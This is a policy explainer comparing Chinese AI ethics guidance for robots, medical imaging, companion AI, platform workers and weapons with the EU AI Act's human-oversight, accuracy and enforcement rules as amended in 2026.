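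## What does the guidance require of robots, medical AI and other uses?

An ethics committee applies the same six criteria to a chatbot and a surgical robot. Chinese guidelines for particular uses are more specific, and the best of them set out who can step in, when and how. Most are voluntary, but the rules on companion AI are binding.

### AI applications in general

TC260's Ethics-Safety Guidelines of May 2026 cover the widest range of uses. The draft was dated 17 April and comments were due by 26 April, according to LexisNexis, so the public had about nine days to respond. Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and the AI company DeepSeek helped write the guidelines, according to the World Internet Conference. Companies that draft their own guidance know what is workable, but they have little reason to ask for much beyond what they already do. SESEC says the guidelines distil mainstream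 industry practice and are meant especially to help small and medium-sized firms.

TC260's official explanation, which SESEC translated, lists nine principles:

1. Promote human well-being and use AI for good.
2. Respect the right to life above all else.
3. Uphold fairness and remove prejudice and discrimination.
4. Manage risks appropriately and prevent illegal activity and abuse.
5. Be open and transparent, so that people can trace what an application did.
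6. Protect privacy and security.
7. Keep AI controllable and trustworthy, with control in human hands.
8. Govern in an agile way, with different parties working together.
9. Share the benefits widely and reject monopolies.

Most of these principles already appear in the 2019 Principles and the 2021 Norms. The right to life was not a separate principle before, and it matters most for machines that can injure people.

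The committee also expects everyone, at a minimum, to maintain human control, prevent misuse of data and pay attention to vulnerable groups. It singles out five fields: life and health, social governance, news and information, knowledge production, and finance. People should be able to control an application, respond to emergencies and intervene "at key stages", as the World Internet Conference quotes the text. For the bank's loan model, sensible stages would be the launch, each refusal and any sudden jump in refusals.

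The remaining advice varies by role. Developers should be very cautious, keep their applications transparent, controllable and traceable, and not focus only on metrics. For instance, a developer who trained a loan model only to reduce defaults could reach the target by refusing every borderline applicant. Service providers should guarantee a right to opt out, collect as little data as possible and set up ways to intervene in an emergency. Users should obey the law, use AI sensibly and protect themselves.

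The right to opt out is the clearest form of user control in the guidelines. TC260 describes users as people who use a system, product or service in their work or daily life. Like the 2021 Norms, this description does not make clear whether a loan applicant counts as a user.

Users should also keep their own judgment and not rely blindly on AI, according to Mok. The bank could test its loan officers on this by mixing 50 deliberately wrong recommendations into a month's files and counting how many they catch. If they catch only ten, their power to overrule the model does little to protect applicants.

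### Robots

The Ethics Guidelines for Research and Development of Intelligent Robots, which MOST issued on 30 November 2026, cover machines that make decisions and physically act on them. Gong Ke, of the drafting subcommittee, told 刘 that engineers can often undo a software error, while a robot's mistake may be physical and irreversible. Revenue at China's larger robotics companies reached 165.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 24.5% on a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026).

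A robot should carry an easily recognisable mark that identifies it as a robot. Developers may not hide that it is not human or make it imitate a person so closely that people mistake it for one. Gao Xuesong, a researcher whom Liu interviewed, considers the mark necessary because people can decide how to deal with a robot only if they know it is one.

Developers should also build in a way for people to intervene manually and take control from the robot. People should be able to pause the robot, adjust what it is doing or end its operation when necessary, as 温 reports. This is broader than Article 3(4) of the 2021 Norms, where the verb probably covers only a pause. The subcommittee's robot guidelines use separate words for pausing (暂停) and terminating (终止), so they clearly include both.

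Stopping a robot safely can be harder than stopping a program. If a carer cuts the power to a robot that is lifting a nursing home resident out of bed, the robot may drop the resident. A safe design would hold the person still, let the carer lower its arms by hand and only then shut down. The carer also needs time to react. At 1.5 metres a second, a robot covers three metres in the two seconds a person might take to notice a problem and reach the stop button.

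For this reason, the guidelines' extra requirements for highly autonomous robots may be more useful than the stop function. If a robot keeps learning and adapting its behaviour, developers should monitor how this affects people's ability to supervise it. They should set up dedicated human supervision, define which decisions the robot can make alone, and specify when a person must confirm an action. In the nursing home, the robot might move around an empty room by itself but wait for a carer's approval before each lift. The carer could then step in before any harm is done, instead of relying on an emergency stop after something has started to go wrong.

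Developers should reassess the risks after a major technical update, or when a system gains new functions, becomes more autonomous or moves to a different setting. An ethics committee should repeat its review if necessary. The nursing-home robot would need a new assessment before it worked in family homes, where there may be children, pets and no trained carer. Li Tao of Nankai University told Liu that supervision requires a real ability to understand, judge and intervene. By that standard, an untrained relative with a stop button only partly supervises the robot.

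The subcommittee also dealt with emotional harm. Developers of robots for children, older people or people with disabilities should carry out a special risk assessment and guard against excessive dependence, emotional manipulation and improper inducement. If a robot provides long-term companionship, they should examine whether users may become attached to it and find it hard to leave, and give users a way to end both a conversation and the whole relationship. They may not optimise for longer use or stronger attachment.

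That last rule is unusually concrete, because a reviewer can ask to see the targets a company used in training and product tests. But a company could get around it fairly easily by optimising for user satisfaction instead. If lonely users give the highest ratings to the robot they are most attached to, the result may be much the same. A reviewer would therefore also need to look at how people's use changes over several months.

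The robot guidelines are for research institutions and researchers "to consult and use" (参考使用), according to 谷's People's Daily report *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引* (2026). The same subcommittee used this wording in its February 2024 guidelines on brain-computer interfaces (科技部, *脑机接口研究伦理指引*, 2024). A company does not break the law just by ignoring the robot guidelines. They could still matter in an ethics review, particularly for robots that strongly affect people's emotions or health, which may need expert re-examination.

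Technical standards could eventually supply the missing detail, such as how fast a robot must respond to a stop command. In February 2026, China released a national framework of standards for humanoid robots that covers safety and ethics, according to TechNode's *China releases first national standard framework for humanoid robots and embodied AI* (2026).

### Medical imaging

AI imaging software looks for signs of disease in X-rays, CT scans and similar images. The medical subcommittee of the national ethics committee wrote the guidelines on research in this field, *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引* (2026), and MOST announced them on 28 August. They cover work on algorithms, clinical validation and putting results into practice. Their reference list includes the 2019 Principles and the 2021 Norms, so these older texts informed later guidance even though they are not binding.

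Clause 3.3 limits AI to an assisting role and says a doctor must decide on the final diagnosis and treatment plan, using professional knowledge and the patient's particular circumstances. The subcommittee chose 必须 ("must") here, though most of the text uses 应 ("should"). Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026) summarises the rule as a ban on using AI output as a final diagnosis. Patients have a right to know what the AI does and what its limits and risks are, and can decide whether to accept AI-assisted diagnosis or treatment. Under clause 4.3, people bear final responsibility for the design, deployment and use of the technology.

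The guidelines also define three measures of accuracy, which help to explain why the doctor's judgment matters. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, specificity is the share of healthy cases it clears, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are diseased. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, 100 of whom have a tumour, using software with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The software flags 90 of the people with tumours and 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, or 495. Its precision is therefore 90 / (90 + 495), or about 15%. A doctor who simply accepted the software's findings would wrongly diagnose 495 healthy people with a tumour.

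If doctors examine only the flagged scans to save time, they make the final decision for 585 people and the software in effect makes it for the other 9,415, including those with the ten tumours it missed. The hospital would be following the clause only if a doctor also judged the scans the software cleared. Even then, a doctor who sees the software's answer first may be swayed by it. The guidelines do not specify whether doctors should read a scan before or after seeing that answer. Reading the scan first gives a more independent judgment but loses much of the time the software was supposed to save.

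Results can vary greatly between hospitals. At a specialist clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a tumour, the same software would correctly flag 900 people and wrongly flag 450, which raises its precision to 67%. The subcommittee wants researchers to repeat their tests on different machines, institutions and groups of people. After launch, ethics committees should watch especially for performance drift, a gradual change in accuracy as patients or equipment change.

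Researchers should also label synthetic images and may not use them to exaggerate a model's performance. These are among the most testable demands in China's AI ethics guidance. However, the subcommittee set no minimum for sensitivity, specificity or precision and asks only for a "suitable standard".

The text has no penalties. The clause on the doctor's final decision is only guidance, despite the word "must", and it has influence mainly through the committees that approve research.

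### Companion AI

Companion AI is software that imitates a person and keeps up an emotional relationship with the user, as a friend or romantic partner might. It is popular among young people in China. 环球网's *AI拟人化互动迎来新规范* (2026) describes a Tencent Research Institute survey of 2,903 internet users aged 18 to 40. When they had thoughts that were hard to tell another person, 56.0% chose to confide in AI and 14.4% in a real person. The first figure is striking for such new products, although the wording probably raised it, since the question was only about thoughts that people find hard to share with others.

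The CAC and four other departments issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July (Chen, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026), and Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures* lists them as in force. They are ministerial order number 21, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). They are therefore binding departmental rules, unlike the robot guidelines, and providers can be held liable for violations (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*).

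The measures apply to services for the public in China that imitate a natural person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer continuing emotional interaction. The CAC's draft of December 2025 did not require the interaction to be continuing, so it might have covered a customer-service bot with a warm manner. The final measures seem to cover a talking robot that keeps an elderly person company at home, at least once it is on sale to the public.

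Providers must carry out safety assessments, take measures against addiction and give extra protection to minors and older users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Control therefore rests mainly with the provider while the service is running. This is sensible, because a person who is becoming dependent on a chatbot will find it hard to notice.

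The December draft is evidence of the regulator's aims but not of providers' current duties, because the departments changed the text before adopting it. Article 11 would have required providers to have a member of staff take over the conversation when a user clearly spoke of suicide or self-harm, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Other articles called for an easy way to leave and a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

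Having a human take over would be demanding in practice. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and 100 of them involve a real risk of suicide. A detector that caught 95 of these but also flagged 0.1% of the others would raise about 1,095 alarms a day, and roughly one in 12 would be real. A large company with trained staff on duty at night could manage that, but a start-up probably could not.

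*人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) welcomes the measures as China's first dedicated rules for human-like interactive AI services, but argues that their definitions need work and that they do not separate the duties of direct and indirect providers clearly enough. This matters when one company runs a companion app and another supplies the model behind it, since each could expect the other to prevent harm. The paper also objects to the measures' single standard for identifying vulnerable people and proposes adding mental condition as a factor. A 35-year-old with severe depression, for example, may need more protection than a healthy 70-year-old. But providers would then have to infer users' mental health from their private conversations, which creates a new privacy risk.

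*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes a layered system of related rules for conversation, virtual characters and physical robots, with ethics review underlying all three. When the paper was written in April 2026, the layer for virtual characters was still a draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China.

### Delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers

Platforms use algorithms to assign orders, set delivery times, calculate pay and punish lateness. Article 20 of China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, requires platforms to protect workers' rights to pay, rest and holidays, and to improve the algorithms that affect these matters. The article is binding, but it does not require platforms to have a person check or override an algorithm's decisions. The 2026 Measures do not add this requirement, since they make "algorithmic exploitation" only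 a matter for ethics reviewers to examine.

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law comes closest to a right of human intervention. If an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. A driver whose account the system has closed seems to have a good case under this article, but a rider who dislikes one delivery time probably doesn't.

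Human review of every order would also be unrealistic. If 10,000 riders in a city each carry 40 orders a day, the platform makes 400,000 assignments daily. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take about 3,300 hours, the daily work of more than 400 full-time employees. People can have far more influence over the limits within which the algorithm works than over individual assignments.

Chinese guidance mostly takes this approach. In July 2021 seven national bodies told food-delivery platforms to assess riders against moderate targets (算法取中) rather than use the "strictest algorithm", and to relax delivery times where appropriate. Under labour ministry guidance published in February 2024, platforms should temporarily stop sending orders to workers who have reached the maximum working time. The software then enforces a limit that people set in advance, which protects a tired rider better than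 an override button in a distant office. Both texts are guidance, so their effect depends heavily on pressure from regulators.

### Military AI and nuclear weapons

China's civilian ethics guidance does not determine how its armed forces use AI. China's position on weapons comes from diplomatic papers, which state policy but create no legal duty.

In 2018 China told UN talks in Geneva that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. It defined these weapons very narrowly, as lethal, free of human intervention from start to finish, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate in killing and able to evolve by learning. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, and if the definition requires all five, a manufacturer can take a weapon out of the category by adding a way to stop it after launch.

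A July 2022 Chinese working paper divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. Acceptable weapons can be highly autonomous, but they must remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. This condition closely resembles Article 3(4) of the 2021 Norms, but it is harder to meet in war because an enemy may jam the radio link that carries the order to stop. Under this policy, a commander could let a weapon choose its own targets as long as someone could interrupt it.

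Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a Seoul summit's declaration on military AI, which included a similar commitment. The Lima statement is politically important because it came from both leaders, but it is not a treaty and has no verification system.

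It also covers only the decision itself, so either country could still use AI to detect missile launches, judge whether an attack is real or recommend a response. A leader with ten minutes to decide would have little chance to check the AI's assessment, and so could formally make the decision while relying almost entirely on a machine.

### Who holds control in each case

| Use | Who holds control | At what moment | By what means | Does the text bind? |
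|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI applications in general (TC260, May 2026) | Developers, service providers and users | At key stages and in emergencies | Opting out, human judgment, emergency intervention | No |
| Intelligent robots (MOST, November 2026) | Developers and the people who supervise the robot | Before actions that need confirmation, and during operation | Confirmation points, transfer of control, pausing or ending operation | No, but ethics committees can use it |
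| AI medical imaging research (August 2026) | The doctor; the patient can decline AI help | At the final diagnosis and choice of treatment | The doctor's own decision, informed consent | No, but ethics committees can use it |
| Companion AI (in force 15 July 2026) | Mainly the provider | Before risky services run, and during use | Safety assessments, measures against addiction, extra protection for minors and older users | Yes |
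| Algorithms that manage platform workers | The platform; workers can contest major automated decisions | When setting targets, and after a major decision | Limits on time and workload, explanation, refusal of a purely automated decision | Partly: the 2022 rules and the privacy law bind, the guidance on targets and rest does not |
| Autonomous weapons (papers of 2018 and 2022) | Military commanders and operators | At any time during use | Suspending the weapon | No, a statement of policy |
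| Nuclear weapons (Lima, November 2024) | National leaders | At the decision to use them | A human decision | No, a political commitment |

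## How does China's approach compare with the EU AI Act?

The European Union, like China, began with voluntary principles and later added binding rules. Its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates AI mainly as a product. China's ethics review starts earlier, while a project is still being planned. The EU's main duties on human control do not apply yet, which complicates the comparison.

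### The 2019 guidelines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019, ten weeks before China's 2019 Principles. The guidelines are voluntary and contain seven requirements:

1. Human agency and oversight. People should be able to make informed choices about AI and supervise it.
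2. Technical robustness and safety. Systems should resist attacks, have a fallback plan and give accurate, reproducible results.
3. Privacy and data governance. Developers should protect personal data and check the quality of what they use.
4. Transparency. People should know when they are dealing with AI, and be able to trace and explain its decisions.
5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Developers should avoid unfair bias and make systems accessible.
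6. Societal and environmental well-being. Developers should consider the effects on society, democracy and the environment.
7. Accountability. Auditors should be able to examine a system, and people it harms should have a way to get redress.

Most of these ideas also appear in China's 2021 Norms, but the European experts went further on two practical matters. They described three forms of human oversight, the usual European term for arrangements that let people understand, supervise, override or stop an AI system. A human "in the loop" can intervene in every decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when needed, and one "in command" decides whether and when to use it. A bank could keep a loan officer in the loop for refusals but only on the loop for small approvals.

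The experts also discussed conflicts between requirements, such as when a more accurate model is one that nobody can explain. They said developers should weigh these conflicts, document their choice and not go ahead if there is no acceptable compromise. The Chinese committee did not resolve this problem.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) includes the guidelines among the texts that the AI Act takes into account. Recital 27 of the Act repeats the seven requirements as non-binding principles, but lawmakers also turned several of them into duties. For example, human oversight became Article 14, and robustness became part of Article 15.

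### The Act's risk classes

The AI Act has four risk classes, which depend mostly on what people use a system for:

- Prohibited practices include social scoring and manipulative techniques that cause significant harm.
- High-risk systems come in two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, if the product needs an independent safety check.
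- Some systems carry only transparency duties. A chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, and deepfakes need a label.
- Everything else, such as a spam filter, has almost no duties under the Act.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which helps developers comply, names loss of control as one of these risks. China's frameworks describe this danger in more detail, but the EU's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks is binding.

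The bank's loan model is high-risk in the EU because it scores people's creditworthiness, but in China it would probably not need expert re-examination. Under the EU Act, a provider can sometimes show that an Annex III system is not high-risk because it does only a narrow task, such as sorting documents. That exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, as credit scoring does.

### Human oversight under Article 14

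A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work, as the bank does. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14* explains that the safeguards should match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and that the provider and deployer can each supply some of them.

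*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that human oversight deals with risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data, record keeping and accuracy. A provider therefore cannot excuse a badly tested model by assigning a person to oversee it.

The people who oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, and to notice when it goes wrong. Loan officers, for instance, should know if the model's scores are less reliable for farmers than for other applicants.

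They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness is a modest aim because it does not give a busy loan officer more time to read each file.

The Act also calls for overseers to interpret the output correctly and be able to disregard, override or reverse it. The commentary *EU AI Act human oversight* argues that organisations' most common failure is not giving overseers the authority to do this. If a manager reviews every override as an exception, overseers will soon learn to agree with the model.

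Finally, the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state" (as reprinted by activeMind.legal). This is more precise than Article 3(4) of China's 2021 Norms, which gives people the right to halt AI at any time. A loan model can switch off immediately because applications can wait, but software that controls a lift should first bring the cabin to a floor and open the doors.

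Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya reprints, allows these people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the person operating the system.

Suppose a stadium's cameras wrongly match ten visitors a day with people on a list of banned fans, and each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten. A single checker would confirm about one false match a day. Two independent checkers would both confirm the same false match about once every ten days (10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 a day). If the second person just signs off on the first's decision, the extra check achieves nothing. Real checkers would probably do somewhat worse than this, because a close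 lookalike can fool both.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border guards are among the most likely users of this technology, so this exception could remove much of the protection. China's 2026 Measures have no similar two-person rule.

### Accuracy, duties of deployers, and fines

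Article 15 requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may mean adding backups or a fail-safe plan. If a system keeps learning after launch, the provider must limit the risk that the system's biased output becomes its training data. Security measures must address attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to fool the model.

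Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a number, so it is somewhat vague, like Article 12 of the Norms. But the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, which gives buyers and regulators a figure to test. Suppose the supplier of the loan model declares an error rate of 2%, and the bank finds 50 errors in 1,000 comparable cases. At the declared rate, the bank would expect about 20 errors, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 4.4. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the bank would have good evidence that the declared rate was too low.

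Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. They must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* illustrates this duty with a recruitment tool whose users can override every automatic rejection. If a deployer has reason to think that normal use creates a serious risk, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

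For most Annex III uses, the deployer must also tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make a decision about them. The bank must therefore tell the loan applicant even if only the bank counts as the software's user, whereas the Chinese Norms leave open whether the applicant must be told. The bank must also assess the model's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Legiscope's *EU AI Act effective dates*. For breaches of most high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. Large companies face the higher of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million for such a breach. Smaller companies face the lower amount. Each member state decides how far to fine public bodies, such as public hospitals.

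### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable. National Law Review reports that it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. Most high-risk duties would have begun six days later.

The following dates come from the amended law and from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

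| Duty | Start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans; support for staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Applies |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Applies; enforcement began on 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Applies |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Applies; generators already on the market had until 2 December |
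| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Applies |
| High-risk duties for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 | Postponed by 16 months |
| High-risk duties for Annex I products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed by 12 months |

The postponed duties include those in Articles 14, 15 and 26. A bank in the EU can therefore use a loan model in December 2026 without the Act's oversight arrangements, although data protection and banking laws still apply.

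Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to specify how providers can comply. The EU thus has a similar difficulty to China in turning words such as "robust" into tests. Enforcement of the duties already in force may also be uneven, because some national authorities had not yet been set up when their powers began in August.

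The Omnibus, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also weakened the duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must take measures to support it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This could affect human oversight, since a loan officer who misunderstands the model is unlikely to catch its mistakes. The separate duty to appoint competent overseers for high-risk systems will eventually fill part of the gap.

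High-risk systems already on the market when the new duties begin get even more time, because the duties apply to them only after a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A supplier that launched a loan model for private banks in November 2027 could therefore avoid the high-risk duties for years by leaving its design alone, which discourages improvements the model may need.

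### Point by point

| Point | China's 2026 Measures and related laws | EU AI Act and related laws |
|---|---|---|
| Binding force | Trial measures, already in force, with penalties from other laws | Regulation that binds directly in every member state, with its own fines |
| What triggers a duty | Research and development with ethical risks | Sale or use of a system in a regulated class |
| When the check takes place | Before the project, with later follow-up | Before sale or first use, and after a substantial modification |
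| Who checks | The developer's ethics committee or a service centre, plus a government panel for listed projects | The provider for most Annex III uses; an independent body for many Annex I products |
| Who may stop the system | The committee can suspend the project, and users should be able to intervene | Overseers, deployers, providers and regulators, each with different powers |
| Remedies for affected people | Reports of violations; rights under the privacy law | Complaints to regulators; explanations of some decisions; data protection rights |
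| State and security uses | No general exemption in the Measures, but ministries can make their own rules | Full exemption for military, defence and national security uses; the Act covers police |

The trigger affects who has duties when a bank buys a finished loan model. If a Chinese bank does no development of its own, the supplier is responsible for the ethics review, and the bank may have nothing to submit. An EU bank in the same position will have its own duties from December 2027.

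The reverse is true for research. The AI Act does not cover systems built solely for scientific research, or most research and testing before a product goes on the market. A university could develop a chatbot that changes people's political opinions without an assessment under the Act, as long as the chatbot stayed in the laboratory. In China, the project would probably need both a committee's approval and a review by a government panel. European universities often have ethics boards, and projects with EU research funding go through an ethics check, but these are separate from the Act.

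This difference also matters for the risk of losing control of an AI, because the Chinese review can take place before anyone builds a dangerous experimental agent. But the committee would have to recognise the danger from a written plan.

The EU also relies heavily on developers checking their own systems. For Annex III uses other than biometrics, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration that it complies and keeps the documents for ten years. The supplier of a loan model does not have to show it to anyone outside the company before selling it. A Chinese committee must have an outside member, though that person might not attend the meeting. EU providers, however, must meet more detailed requirements, and authorities can later demand the evidence and fine them.

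The Omnibus gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, stronger powers over some of these providers. The office now supervises many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to provide access to an AI system. To force a company to cooperate, the office can impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. National authorities still supervise most banks and hospitals.

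The EU gives more parties the power to stop an AI system. Besides the overseer's stop button and the deployer's duty to suspend use, a provider must correct, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, and regulators can order it to do so. A Chinese committee can suspend or end a project, but the Measures do not specify whether this applies to copies that customers have already bought. Neither set of rules lets a loan applicant switch off the bank's model.

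Applicants may get more help from data protection law than from AI rules. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. People can generally demand human intervention and contest such a decision. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law provides quite similar rights, and the rights in both places already apply.

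Article 85 of the AI Act adds a right to complain to a regulator, and Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of important decisions based on most Annex III systems. The right to an explanation will probably be of little use before December 2027, because it depends on the high-risk class, which has been postponed. Under China's 2026 Measures, people affected by a system can report violations but have no comparable right.

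The EU AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company develops it. It does cover ordinary policing. Police may use real-time face recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need prior authorisation from a court or independent authority. These limits have applied since February 2025.

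The text of the Chinese Measures has no such exemption, but that does not make them stricter on the state. Under Article 35, a ministry's special ethics rules for its own field take priority if they are consistent with the spirit of the Measures. And because the Measures regulate research and development, a police force that buys a finished system would not need a review merely to use it.

### The hospital's software under EU rules

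Suppose the hospital that wants software to adjust blood-pressure drugs in intensive care were in an EU country. Because the software measures a patient's condition and changes the treatment by itself, it would probably belong to class III, the highest-risk class of medical device. To sell it, a company would need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. That requirement would make the software high-risk under Annex I of the AI Act. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date when the high-risk duties start for AI medical devices.

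The table compares the Chinese process with the EU rules that will apply from that date. China also has a separate approval system for medical devices.

| Stage | China | EU from August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and laboratory work | Approval by the ethics committee and then by a government panel | No approval under the AI Act |
| Tests on patients | The committee examines consent forms and compensation plans | Ethics review and authorisation under medical device law |
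| Before sale | Medical device approval | A notified body checks the device and AI requirements together |
| Control by staff | Users should be able to control, guide and intervene | Trained staff must be able to override the software and stop it safely |
| A loose sensor | Reviewers check robustness and emergency plans | The software must tolerate faults, if necessary with a fail-safe |
| Use for children | New review and re-examination after a major change in risk | New assessment if the original one did not cover children |
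| After approval | Follow-up review, generally every six months | Continuous monitoring by the provider and suspension of use if a serious risk appears |

The EU rules would require the designers to decide what counts as a safe stop. If the software switched off the drip, a patient's blood pressure could fall dangerously within minutes. A better design would hold the last reliable dose until a nurse took over. A Chinese committee could ask for the same design, but its criteria do not mention a safe state.

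Updates to an AI system could cause problems under either approach. Ferrario describes a hospital triage system that prioritises emergency patients during an outbreak of respiratory disease. The provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, and the hospital's own engineers make further changes. The provider insists it is still the same system, while many clinicians believe it needs a full reassessment.

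The AI Act requires a new assessment when a system undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Ferrario recommends describing that purpose more precisely, in terms that auditors can test. For example, if the hospital's documents specified "adults in intensive care", nobody could reasonably argue that children were included. The Chinese trigger, a major change in risk, is more flexible but leaves more room for disagreement.

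The EU rules may not apply to the hospital if it builds the software only for its own patients. Medical device law lets health institutions make devices for their own use without assessment by a notified body, provided that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs and they satisfy other conditions. The AI Act's high-risk class for medical devices covers only those that require independent assessment, so software made under this exception arguably falls outside it. The Chinese review would cover the project whether or not the hospital planned to sell the software.

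A company could also avoid the duties for a time by selling the software before August 2028. If it sold mainly to public hospitals, the 2030 deadline for public authorities might still apply, depending on whether those hospitals count as public authorities.

According to the trade association MedTech Europe, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for medical devices into device law, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping the AI Act's duties alongside that law. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) had warned that Parliament's plan would leave AI devices labelled "high-risk" but without meaningful high-risk duties.

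Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence*, from the association of notified bodies for medical devices, argues instead that developers would have had to meet the same requirements through device law. Machinery, which the Omnibus did move, provides some evidence for this view, because the Commission now has to write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. But until it does, nobody can check that they are equally strict, so the campaigners' concern was reasonable.

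The notified bodies may also become a bottleneck. Those that already certify medical devices must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the duties begin. Team-NB had complained that the one-year postponement was short.

The arrangement could still change before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) explains. Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026. The same day, the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but Health Action International, which does not, has a similar concern. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027,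 according to a progress report by the Council of the EU (2026).

### Which approach is stricter?

The main argument for the EU's approach is enforcement. The AI Act has specific duties, large fines and regulators who can take a product off the market. It also covers the organisations that use AI, which matters because a bank can do harm by using a sound loan model carelessly. In China, a developer who skips an ethics review faces penalties under other laws, and the most detailed guidance on human control is voluntary.

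Supporters of the Chinese approach can reply that it starts earlier and already applies. A committee can refuse a harmful project before the developer has spent years on it, while EU researchers need no approval under the AI Act. Supporters can also point to China's binding rules on algorithms and generative AI, which require many generative services for the public to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms. The EU has no general licence or approval system for chatbots.

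China can also impose large fines. A company that seriously violates the Personal Information Protection Law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its previous year's turnover. That percentage is higher than the AI Act's maximum for most high-risk breaches, but the Chinese fine applies only to violations involving personal information, so a developer who ignored a robot's safety risks without mishandling personal data would not face it.

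According to Geopolitechs, China's six review criteria broadly match the EU's, but China puts more emphasis on controllability and risk prevention. The official language does show this emphasis, and ethics reviewers consider control at an earlier stage. But Articles 14 and 26 of the EU Act explain what control requires in more detail than the Chinese criterion does, including overseers' training and authority, their awareness of automation bias, and a way to stop the system safely.

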